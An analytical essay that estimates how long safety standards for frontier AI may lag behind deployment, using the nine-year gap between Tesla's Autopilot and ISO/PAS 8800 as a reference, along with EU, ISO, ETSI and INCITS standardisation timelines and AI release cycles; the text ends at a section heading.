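# How well does the delay in car safety standards predict the delay for frontier AI?

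## What is a standards lag, and how long was it for machine learning in cars?

Companies usually sell a new kind of machine and find out how it fails before they agree with competitors, testers and officials on a written standard for building it safely. Machine learning in cars followed this order. Machine learning software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and by the mid-2010s carmakers relied on it to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Tesla switched on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in customers' cars in October 2015. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first document devoted to the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles in December 2024, a little over nine years later.

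A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If we count from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and assume the same lag as for machine learning in cars, a comparable safety standard would arrive around January 2032. The reference class for this prediction, meaning the set of past cases it is based on, has only one member.

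The nine-year lag for cars is less certain than it looks. It is the difference between two chosen dates, and other defensible choices give lags ranging from more than ten years to less than zero. Cars and chatbots also differ in ways that matter a good deal when inferring one lag from the other.

### What counts as a standard

Here, *standard* means a document of rules or guidance that the members of a recognised standards body have agreed on by consensus. ISO is one such body, a worldwide federation of national members (DIN for Germany, ANSI for the United States). Its technical committees write the documents, each in its own field. The 2024 AI document came from the road vehicles committee's subcommittee for electrical and electronic components.

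The joint rulebook of ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC, ISO/IEC (2026), defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", so not everybody has to agree. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection meets that description. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has a right to a hearing and an appeal, not a veto. A determined minority can therefore delay and weaken a document, but will find it much harder to stop it.

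A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The European Union's harmonised standards fall between voluntary and mandatory. The European Commission requests them to accompany a law, and once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with that law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, but a standards body did not write it, so it is not a standard in the sense above.

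Governments regulate permission to sell a car separately, in two main ways. Under type approval, which Europe uses, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. A lag measured to the day a regulation in an approval system becomes enforceable can differ by years from a lag measured to the day a voluntary standard becomes available.

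### From proposal to publication at ISO

An ISO project starts with a proposal, typically from a national member or a committee's own secretariat. The committee's participating members then have 12 weeks, by default, to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four members (five in the larger committees) must commit experts to do the work.

The experts then produce a working draft. When they agree on it, the whole committee receives a committee draft and has eight to 16 weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment and circulate new drafts until the chair judges that consensus exists. All of ISO's national members then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. It passes with two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. If the text still needs technical changes, a final draft goes to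 another six-week vote. ISO then has six weeks to publish.

ISO offers committees tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. Committees have about 23 months to draft on the 36-month track and about 11 on the 24-month track. Both tracks also include roughly a year for translation, the enquiry vote, the resolution of comments and publication, so a committee can save time only on the drafting, however urgent the subject. On the list of new proposals that ISO (2026) circulated for February 2026, the great majority of those with a track are on the 36-month one, and only a handful are on the 18-month one.

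ISO automatically cancels a project that has spent more than 36 months in the work programme without reaching the final-draft stage, though it allows one extension of up to 12 months. It also cancels a project that is not at the enquiry stage six months before the limit. However, the 36 months begin only when the members have approved the proposal. Before that, a committee can hold a subject for up to 24 months as a "preliminary work item", a category that ISO/IEC recommend for emerging technologies that are not yet mature enough for a timetable. The rules therefore allow more than six years before the final-draft stage, made up of two years of preliminary work, a 12-week ballot, three years in the work programme and a one-year extension.

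When the market needs a document soon, a committee may publish its final working draft as a *publicly available specification*, or PAS. ISO's 2024 document on AI in cars is a PAS. A PAS skips the committee draft and the 12-week vote of all national members, but ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. A full International Standard has no such limit.

### The lag as a subtraction

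A standards lag is the time from a stated start event, a technology in public use, to a stated end event, a published or enforceable safety standard for it:

*lag = end date − start date*

Nothing in the formula keeps the result positive. If a standards body publishes before the public gets the product, the lag is negative.

The calendar lag is this figure in months or years. The generation lag is the same figure in product generations:

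*generation lag = calendar lag ÷ length of one product cycle*

Suppose a standard arrives six years after a product. The standard is two generations late if makers replace the product every three years, but twelve generations late if they replace it every six months. In the second case, the standard may be based on a product that nobody sells any more. Forecasts that apply one industry's lag to another can therefore differ greatly depending on whether they measure the lag in years or in product generations.

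A third quantity is the open lag, where the end event has not happened yet. Its final length is unknown, but it is at least the time from the start event to today. Averaging only the finished cases gives a figure that is too short, because it leaves out the slowest cases.

### What carmakers already had

When Autopilot arrived, car electronics already had a safety standard. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctions such as a dead sensor, a flipped memory cell or a programming mistake. It grades hazards by severity. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, describes ISO 26262 as the backbone of safety in the car industry and traces it to IEC 61508, an older general standard for electronic safety systems.

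A trained model can cause a crash without any malfunction. UL, the American safety organisation, gives the example of a model that does not detect an animal on the road or mistakes it for something else, even though the hardware works and the code runs as written. The fault lies in what the developers specified or failed to specify, and it goes unnoticed until the car encounters an animal.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers failures of this kind. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the hazards that arise when a system does exactly what its designers built it to do, but that is not good enough. It applies where safety depends on the car using sensors and processing to perceive its surroundings, as in emergency braking or automated driving. The main text covers inadequate perception, whatever technique the maker used, and an annex discusses machine learning.

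Two years earlier, in April 2020, UL published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It sets goals for the argument but doesn't prescribe a test. The safety case covers the whole autonomous vehicle, and machine learning is again one topic among many.

In November 2024, a month before ISO's AI document appeared, Ullrich and colleagues published a survey in which they agreed with an earlier analysis that neither functional safety nor SOTIF deals sufficiently with the particular problems of AI. The main gap they identified was data. A trained model's behaviour depends on the examples in its training set, and further training changes the model's internal weights, which makes earlier proofs of safety obsolete. The car standards of the time gave data little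 explicit attention. General AI standards from ISO and IEC, which are not specific to cars, covered data and a system's whole life cycle better.

This is the judgement of four German engineers and not a measurement, but it fits the documents. Lack of effort was not the problem. According to the same survey, 102 standards on AI safety assurance for automated driving were in progress, about a quarter of them in the joint ISO and IEC committee for artificial intelligence.

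### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers and leaves out

The nine-year lag ended in 2024, when ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). The 172-page document applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. Most of it concerns machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For malfunctions of an AI system, it adapts the relevant clauses of ISO 26262. For systems that work as built but still fall short, it extends ISO 21448 and adds a causal model of the shortcomings, which developers use to derive safety requirements for the AI component. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to tune its own performance. ISO 21448 does not apply because the unit does not perceive the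 road, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. For some simple AI technology, ISO 26262 alone is enough.

The new material follows a model's life cycle, with chapters on deriving safety requirements, choosing an architecture, designing and checking datasets, testing, and monitoring in the field, including when to retrain a model and put the new version through approval again. This answers much of Ullrich and colleagues' complaint about data.

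The omissions matter more for a comparison with frontier AI:

- Hazard and risk analysis is out of scope. Engineers do it for the whole vehicle, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or another specific standard.
- The development of AI outside the vehicle is out of scope too, although the document does consider how such AI affects the car.
- There are no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.
- There is no detailed treatment of particular methods, and deep neural networks are the example ISO give of what the document does not go into. Those are the networks that do most of the seeing in a modern car.

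It also sets no pass/fail thresholds. ISO explains that, because there are so many applications and the technology moves so fast, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The document instead offers principles for an assurance argument, which each developer has to build for its own project.

After nine years, the car industry had an agreed way to argue that a learning system is safe enough, but no agreed numerical thresholds for how safe it must be. The lag for thresholds has not ended. Anyone who forecasts that frontier AI will have "a standard" by some date should say whether they mean a way to argue for safety or a threshold, since a threshold is much harder to write.

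ISO is revising ISO/PAS 8800 and has already changed its plan once. On 10 February 2026 it marked the document for revision and registered proposals to replace it with a PAS in two parts. On 3 March it received a proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), this time as a full International Standard. On 16 March it recorded the proposal for the second part of the PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), as abandoned. On 7 October 2026 it entered the new Part 1 in its work programme, together with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026).

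Part 1 is to define terms and concepts. Part 2 is to set general requirements for any AI technology, leaving detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning, to later parts that are not yet on the programme. On ISO's usual tracks, Parts 1 and 2 would appear between April 2028 and October 2029, twelve and a half to fourteen years after Autopilot. The committee is under some pressure because the existing PAS reaches its six-year limit in December 2030.

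In June 2026 the same working group also began two supporting technical reports, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). Experts are evidently still working out how to measure the safety of a learning system in a car.

### The range of car lags

Two possible start events have firm dates. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The end event could be one of the documents above or the June 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving, which, unlike those documents, is a legal instrument.

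| End event | Date | Lag from Autopilot (October 2015) | Lag from Waymo's driverless public rides (October 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | April 2020 | 4 years 6 months | minus 6 months |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | 6 to 7 years | 1 to 2 years |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | 9 years 2 months | 4 years 2 months |
| UN regulation on automated driving | June 2026 | 10 years 8 months | 5 years 8 months |
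| ISO 8800 as a full International Standard | not published by October 2026 | open, 11 years so far | open, 6 years so far |

The finished lags range from minus six months to ten years and eight months. Adding them to ChatGPT's release date gives forecasts for frontier AI standards from May 2022, before the release, to July 2033. A forecast that AI will follow the same path as cars therefore needs to specify which lag it uses.

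The comparison should also include a third start event, the first use of learned perception in series-production cars, but it has no clear date. Suppliers had been selling cameras that recognised pedestrians and other vehicles for years before Autopilot, and trained classifiers did part of that work. Outsiders could seldom tell how much of a camera's software was learned and how much was written by hand. Measured from this earlier start, every lag would be longer than the Autopilot column shows.

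The lag for UL 4600 is negative because "public use" came after years of supervised testing. Developers had been running automated cars on public roads with trained staff on board to take over, so UL 4600 could draw on plenty of experience, rather than foresight, before the first member of the public got into a car with nobody at the wheel. The negative figure is weaker grounds for optimism about frontier AI if frontier AI has no comparable period before release.

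The best figure for the comparison is about nine years, from October 2015 to December 2024, mainly because both dates concern machine learning in a car that an ordinary customer can buy. Waymo's date concerns an automated driving system, which is software and hardware that do the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions of road, speed and weather (the operational design domain). Measuring the lag from Waymo's rides to a document on machine learning would mix two technologies. So would measuring it from Autopilot, which needs an attentive driver, to UL 4600, which is about vehicles that don't need a driver.

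ISO/PAS 8800 is also the closest match for what people mean when they ask about standards for frontier AI. They want to know when there will be a consensus document specifically about this technology, not when an older, broader document will partly apply to it. The UN regulation is the better end event for measuring the delay in law, which was nearly eleven years.

The lag of nine years and two months could be too short or too long. Cars used learned perception before 2015, so the true wait was longer. A PAS also ranks below an International Standard, and if only an International Standard counts, the wait is not over. But UL 4600 and ISO 21448 covered part of the subject years earlier, so the industry had some guidance before the end of 2024. About nine years is a reasonable estimate, with an uncertainty of several years on each side, so the extra two months are not meaningful.

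Drafting cannot account for most of the nine years. The 2026 rules give a project at most four years to reach its final draft, and if the earlier rules were similar, at least five years passed before the project that became ISO/PAS 8800 formally began. Part of the reason is that ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448, which came out only in 2022. ISO/IEC sensibly tell committees to give priority to standards on which others depend, but this means that work on a document at the end of such a chain has to wait for all the documents before it. The AI document came out within three years of ISO 21448.

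## How far have standards for frontier AI lagged so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, no recognised standards body is known to have published a standard on the risks particular to frontier models. But developers have written safety policies for their own models, the European Union has a code of practice, and standards bodies have published standards on AI in general. The lag so far ranges from ten months to more than four years, depending on which kind of document we count as ending it.

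GPT-4 is the other possible start event. It came out in March 2023, was much more capable than the first ChatGPT, and fits the word "frontier" better. ChatGPT came out only four months earlier, so the choice between them hardly changes the lag, whereas for cars Autopilot and Waymo were five years apart.

The end events are harder to sort because a standard's strength can mean either how many parties had to agree to the text or what happens to a developer who ignores it. The EU's code, for example, needed less agreement than an ISO standard but has more legal force. Since the definition of a standard requires consensus, the ranking here is by agreement, starting with texts that a single company can write and change on its own.

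### Texts by the developers

Anthropic published the first company safety framework for frontier AI risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In such a framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with making a biological weapon, explains how it will test for them, and commits to safeguards if a model has them. Other developers followed, many after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of these documents.

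That assessment uses 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The criteria adapt principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and build on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which found that company practice often lacked the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries. Campos and colleagues were proposing their own framework, so they had a reason to find fault with the existing ones. Their criticism is still plausible, because each company wrote its own framework and no outsider had to approve it.

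Lawmakers have begun to rely on these texts anyway. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the trade publication CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response, with the EU's code also in mind. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company's older Preparedness Framework defines how it handles the most serious risks, including internally, and that the Governance Framework turns the relevant parts into a public document aimed at specific legal obligations. A law can therefore require a company to have a framework but leave most of the content up to the company.

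The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, issued a series of technical reports in 2025 on how developers of frontier AI assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks from them. The reports describe practice across several companies, but they are not binding, and critics of the industry had no vote on them.

### The EU's code of practice

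The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further than the developers' own texts. Independent experts drafted it under the European Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. It applies only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, and covers risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are mandatory. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes.

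One of the chapter's commitments, on who inside the company answers for systemic risk, gives an idea of the level of detail. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, Commitment 8 has three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe the arrangement in its own safety framework.
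- Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

These requirements concern organisation. An auditor could check whether a company has named a risk owner, but would find it much harder to judge whether its risk culture is healthy. DG CNECT's report, published in October 2026, fifteen months after the code, is still about how to interpret the commitment. It examines the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist for Measure 8.1, which it found most in need of clarification. The car industry is in much the same position, with ISO's experts now writing technical reports on how to apply ISO/PAS 8800.

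### Standards on AI in general

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, thirteen months after the release of ChatGPT. It requires an organisation that develops or uses AI to set up a management system, meaning policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and regular reviews. It applies to a bank with a credit-scoring model as much as to OpenAI, and it has no requirements specific to biological weapons or other frontier risks.

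ISO's shortest track takes 18 months, so the committee must have started work before ChatGPT came out. The gap was only thirteen months because a project on AI management that was already under way happened to finish soon after the release. UL 4600 had a similar head start on Waymo's public rides.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a closer match, ETSI EN 304 223, on 15 January 2026. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) reports that it sets 13 principles for securing AI models and systems, from design to end of life, and expressly covers deep neural networks and generative AI. It deals with threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. IDM's *Global Framework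 to Secure AI Systems* reports that national standards organisations voted to approve it, so it meets the definition of a standard.

EN 304 223 came three years and two months after ChatGPT. It mostly protects the model from attackers, whereas people who worry about frontier AI mainly want protection from what the model can do, or can help somebody do. ETSI's planned follow-up report on applying the principles to generative AI is to focus instead on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. The lag would be a good measure if we counted any safety-related standard from a recognised body covering models like ChatGPT. China's national standard on the security of generative AI services, in force since November 2025, would then count too.

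### The European harmonised standards

The EU's harmonised standards for AI are so late that the EU changed a law partly because of the delay. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, more than a year before the final AI Act was published. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. It could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the part on quality management, because that standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's requirements.

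The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August, which the committee also missed, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, last updated on 21 October 2026.

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took the unusual step of refusing to register proposals for new AI standards unless these were directly linked to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The boards conceded that some of the proposals met a real market need. The freeze was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The request doesn't cover general-purpose models, so nobody could open a project on them in the committee during the freeze.

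Two weeks later the boards adopted a package of measures aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, as set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. This saves time but means publishing texts before the committee has corrected their known faults. The process has also been criticised for its secrecy, and in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to ensure more openness.

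One standard, EN 18286, has been completed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It specifies a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything." That is an overstatement, because the standard helps companies comply with only one article of the AI Act, Article 17.

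As of early December 2026, only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act appears to have been cited. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports it as the first and mentions no others, and in late October the European Parliament's researchers described the rest as still in development. The standard on risk management, which matters most for a comparison with frontier AI, was still a draft in the autumn, and DIN (2026) held the German public enquiry on it until 11 November. If the draft is approved in the vote, the October 2025 shortcut could allow it to be published soon afterwards, but the full set of standards is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

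The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but DIN notes in its summary of the scope that the draft does not specify acceptable levels. ISO/PAS 8800 has the same limitation.

Meanwhile the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026, were about to arrive before the standards that would help companies meet them. The EU moved the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bears the date 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, with six days to spare. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates:

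- For sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.
- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the regulation's recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. It adds that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start then even if the committee is late again.

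This episode is only partly about frontier AI, because "high-risk" in the AI Act refers to what a system is used for, while "frontier" refers to how capable a model is. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. The high-risk standards matter for a frontier model only when somebody builds it into a high-risk system, and they then apply to that system.

The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and following them would bring the same presumption of compliance. By October 2026, however, the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers to the code of practice, which the Parliament's researchers say cannot provide that presumption. CEN, CENELEC and the Commission took three years and five months to get from the first request, in May 2023, to the first citation, in October 2026. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose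 models in December 2026 and the work went at the same pace, the first would have legal effect around May 2030, seven and a half years after ChatGPT. This rough estimate is optimistic, since most of the standards in the first request are taking longer than EN 18286 did.

### Projects on frontier and generative AI

The United States has the only known project at a recognised standards body that is specifically about frontier risks. ANSI's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (16 June 2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join it. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, is to write a framework covering every stage of managing the unique risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The framework is designated INCITS 594202x, where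 "202x" stands for a publication year not yet known. The director of the Frontier Model Forum is one of the project's public backers, so the framework is likely to draw on the Forum's technical reports.

In June the project was still recruiting contributors, and there was no sign of a published text by December 2026. The notice gives no target date, and ISO's timetables do not bind INCITS. But if the work takes 18 to 36 months, as ISO projects are meant to, the standard would appear between December 2027 and June 2029, five to six and a half years after ChatGPT.

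ISO and IEC have a related project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. It was a proposal in April 2026, so on ISO's usual timelines it would be published at about the same time as the American document. It could matter a good deal in practice because frontier frameworks depend on tests, but it covers generative AI of any capability, including small models that draft product descriptions.

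The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, is further down the ranking. It plans to turn existing standards and frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can use to check models, infrastructure and applications. The Linux Foundation, which hosts Appia, lists Google, Microsoft, Arm and Mastercard among its members. Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification company that also belongs to Appia, says that members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them. They had not written any specifications when Appia launched.

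Appia's specifications will not be standards in the sense used here, at least at first, because only members take part. They could become standards later, because the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, under which Appia operates, can submit specifications to ISO and IEC for adoption. SPDX, a format for listing software components, became an international standard that way in 2021. The harder problem is that Appia mainly translates existing texts into checks, and there is no consensus standard for frontier risks to translate yet, only the code and the companies' own frameworks.

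### The lags so far

The table lists the end events from the least to the most agreement behind them, with open lags counted to December 2026.

| End event | Subject | Date | Lag from ChatGPT (November 2022) | Lag from GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company safety framework | frontier risks | September 2023 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Frontier Model Forum technical reports | frontier risks | 2025 | about 2½ years | about 2 years |
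| Appia specifications | AI in general | none known | open, 4 years 1 month so far | open, 3 years 9 months so far |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | frontier risks | July 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 4 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI in general | December 2023 | 1 year 1 month | 9 months |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | security of AI in general | January 2026 | 3 years 2 months | 2 years 10 months |
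| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | generative AI | proposal in April 2026 | open, 4 years 1 month so far | open, 3 years 9 months so far |
| INCITS 594202x | frontier risks | none known | open, 4 years 1 month so far | open, 3 years 9 months so far |
| EN 18286, cited in the Official Journal | high-risk systems | October 2026 | 3 years 11 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Harmonised standards for general-purpose models | general-purpose models | no request by October 2026 | open, 4 years 1 month so far | open, 3 years 9 months so far |

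The open lags are only minimums. The lag for the INCITS standard is four years and one month so far, but the standard might appear next spring or in 2029, or the committee might give up. The lag already rules out any forecast that such a standard would arrive within four years.

Leaving out unfinished standards understates the average delay. The three finished consensus standards in the table (ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI EN 304 223 and EN 18286) came out 13, 38 and 47 months after ChatGPT, an average of about 33 months. The other three (ISO/IEC 42119-8, INCITS 594202x and the harmonised standards for general-purpose models) are still unfinished after 49 months. If all three came out today, the average for the six would be about 41 months. They will not come out today, so the true average is higher.

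Leaving out the standards that are still missing biases the average lag downward. All the lags start on the same day, so a missing standard has already taken longer than every standard that has appeared. The median is more reliable because it does not depend on how late the slowest standards turn out to be. Three of the six standards have appeared, so the median lag must be at least four years.

Six cases is a very small sample, and another author could choose different ones. The table also omits standards that nobody has thought of yet, and no statistical method can fill that gap. A standard counts as an open case only once somebody has proposed it or left an obvious place for it, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models.

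### If only consensus standards count

If the EU code counts as the end event, the lag for frontier AI is two years and eight months, more than six years shorter than the car industry's. However, neither the code nor a company framework is a standard. No national members voted on them, and opponents had no right of appeal. A company can also revise its own framework whenever it likes, within legal limits. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats frameworks and standards as two kinds of document and compares them.

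However, if a standard's purpose is to tell engineers and managers what to do, the code already does part of that job. The Commission calls codes and harmonised standards similar, in that both are practical tools for complying with the Act. A developer who wants to know what European regulators expect of a frontier model will learn far more from the code than from ISO/IEC 42001, which is indisputably a standard.

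But if company documents count for AI, they must also count for cars, which shortens the car lag. Waymo published a report on its approach to safety in October 2017, two years after Autopilot. Eleven car and technology companies, including BMW, Volkswagen and Intel, published a joint paper on safe automated driving in July 2019, three years and nine months after Autopilot. That paper is a fair counterpart to the Frontier Model Forum's reports, which took about two and a half years. Frontier AI developers were quicker with both single-company and joint documents, but by roughly one year each time rather than six.

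The result changes if we count only consensus standards. For AI in general, the lag is then between 13 months and almost four years. No consensus standard specifically about frontier risks has been finished, so the lag for those risks is at least four years and one month from ChatGPT, or three years and nine months from GPT-4. Such a standard would be the counterpart of ISO/PAS 8800. On that comparison, the nine-year forecast could not have failed yet, because it points to January 2032.

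The start of formal work can be compared without waiting for a finished standard. The project that became ISO/PAS 8800 appears to have formally started at least five years after Autopilot. ANSI announced the INCITS project three years and seven months after ChatGPT. The gap of about a year and a half is a rough measure, because the car figure is inferred from ISO's current rules and a national project is easier to launch than an international one. It is still the best evidence so far that the lag for frontier AI, in years, may turn out shorter than the lag for cars.

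## Does a faster release cycle make the lag longer?

AI companies replace their products much faster than carmakers do. There is good evidence that this lengthens the generation lag, because more models come and go before a standard appears, even if its date stays the same. The size of that lag depends heavily on what counts as a generation. Constant releases could also lengthen the calendar lag by postponing the standard, but there is little evidence that they do. People often mix these two claims when they infer that AI standards will lag further behind.

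### How long a car generation lasts

Established Western carmakers take roughly three to five years to bring a new model from first plans to production, compared with about two years in China (Carscoops, 2026). McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* puts the time at about 24 months for Chinese makers of electric cars and up to 45 months for mass-market makers. The fastest Chinese carmakers do it in 18 months, according to World Auto Forum's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*.

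The generation lag depends more on the time between redesigns than on the time spent on development. Established makers have historically redesigned their cars about every five years and their pickups about every ten, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Some models stay on sale for longer. The consultancy AlixPartners, cited by World Auto Forum, found that foreign brands' models on sale in China were 5.4 years old on average, while a steady five-year cycle would give an average of about two and a half years.

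Four to seven years is therefore a reasonable range for a car generation at an established maker. The nine-year lag of ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in cars, is 1.3 to 2.3 generations. At the Chinese pace of two years per generation, it would be 4.5 generations.

### How often the best AI model changes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score and records which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

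Releases have not slowed since. Globaia's chart of Epoch's scores shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest score yet in November 2026. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing index, said Google was still accelerating its releases.

The EU published its code of practice 28 months after GPT-4 came out. In that time, eleven later models set new records on Epoch's index, on nine different dates. Counting these records is better than dividing 28 months by the seven-week median, which gives about 17 generations. That is too many because GPT-4 alone held the lead for almost a year.

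At seven weeks per generation, an AI standard would have to appear nine to 16 weeks after the model to lag by as many generations as car standards do. ISO's vote on an enquiry draft alone takes 12 weeks.

However, this comparison is unfair to AI. A car generation is one maker's full redesign, while Epoch's record can pass from one company to another on a tiny improvement. Epoch AI says it counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, a month after GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, but their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the lead now changes faster but by smaller margins. If we counted a new car generation whenever any maker launched slightly better driver assistance, nine years would contain far more than two generations.

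A fairer comparison follows one developer's main product. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4 and one month after the code of practice. By this measure, the code was less than one generation late. GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months after GPT-5, so the cycle is getting shorter. But these version numbers are partly marketing, and they don't reflect large changes in between, such as o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. Other releases are more like a carmaker's facelifts than its redesigns. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between November 2025 and May 2026, six to eleven weeks apart.

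| Lag | What counts as a generation | Length of a generation | Generation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 after Autopilot, 9 years | redesign of a pickup | 10 years | 0.9 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 after Autopilot, 9 years | redesign of a car, established maker | 4 to 7 years | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 after Autopilot, 9 years | Chinese vehicle programme | 1½ to 2 years | 4.5 to 6 |
| EU code after GPT-4, 28 months | OpenAI's next numbered flagship | 29 months | just under 1 |
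| EU code after GPT-4, 28 months | new record on Epoch's index | median 7 weeks | 9 to 11, counted |
| Consensus standard on frontier risks after GPT-4, open, 45 months so far | OpenAI's next numbered flagship | 13 to 29 months | 2 so far |
| Consensus standard on frontier risks after GPT-4, open, 45 months so far | new record on Epoch's index | median 7 weeks | at least 18 so far |

A five-year car cycle is 37 times as long as Epoch's seven-week figure, but only two to five times as long as the gap between OpenAI's numbered flagships. The 37-fold ratio compares the whole AI industry with a single carmaker, so it doesn't show that AI moves dozens of times faster than cars.

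### How far models move during one ISO project

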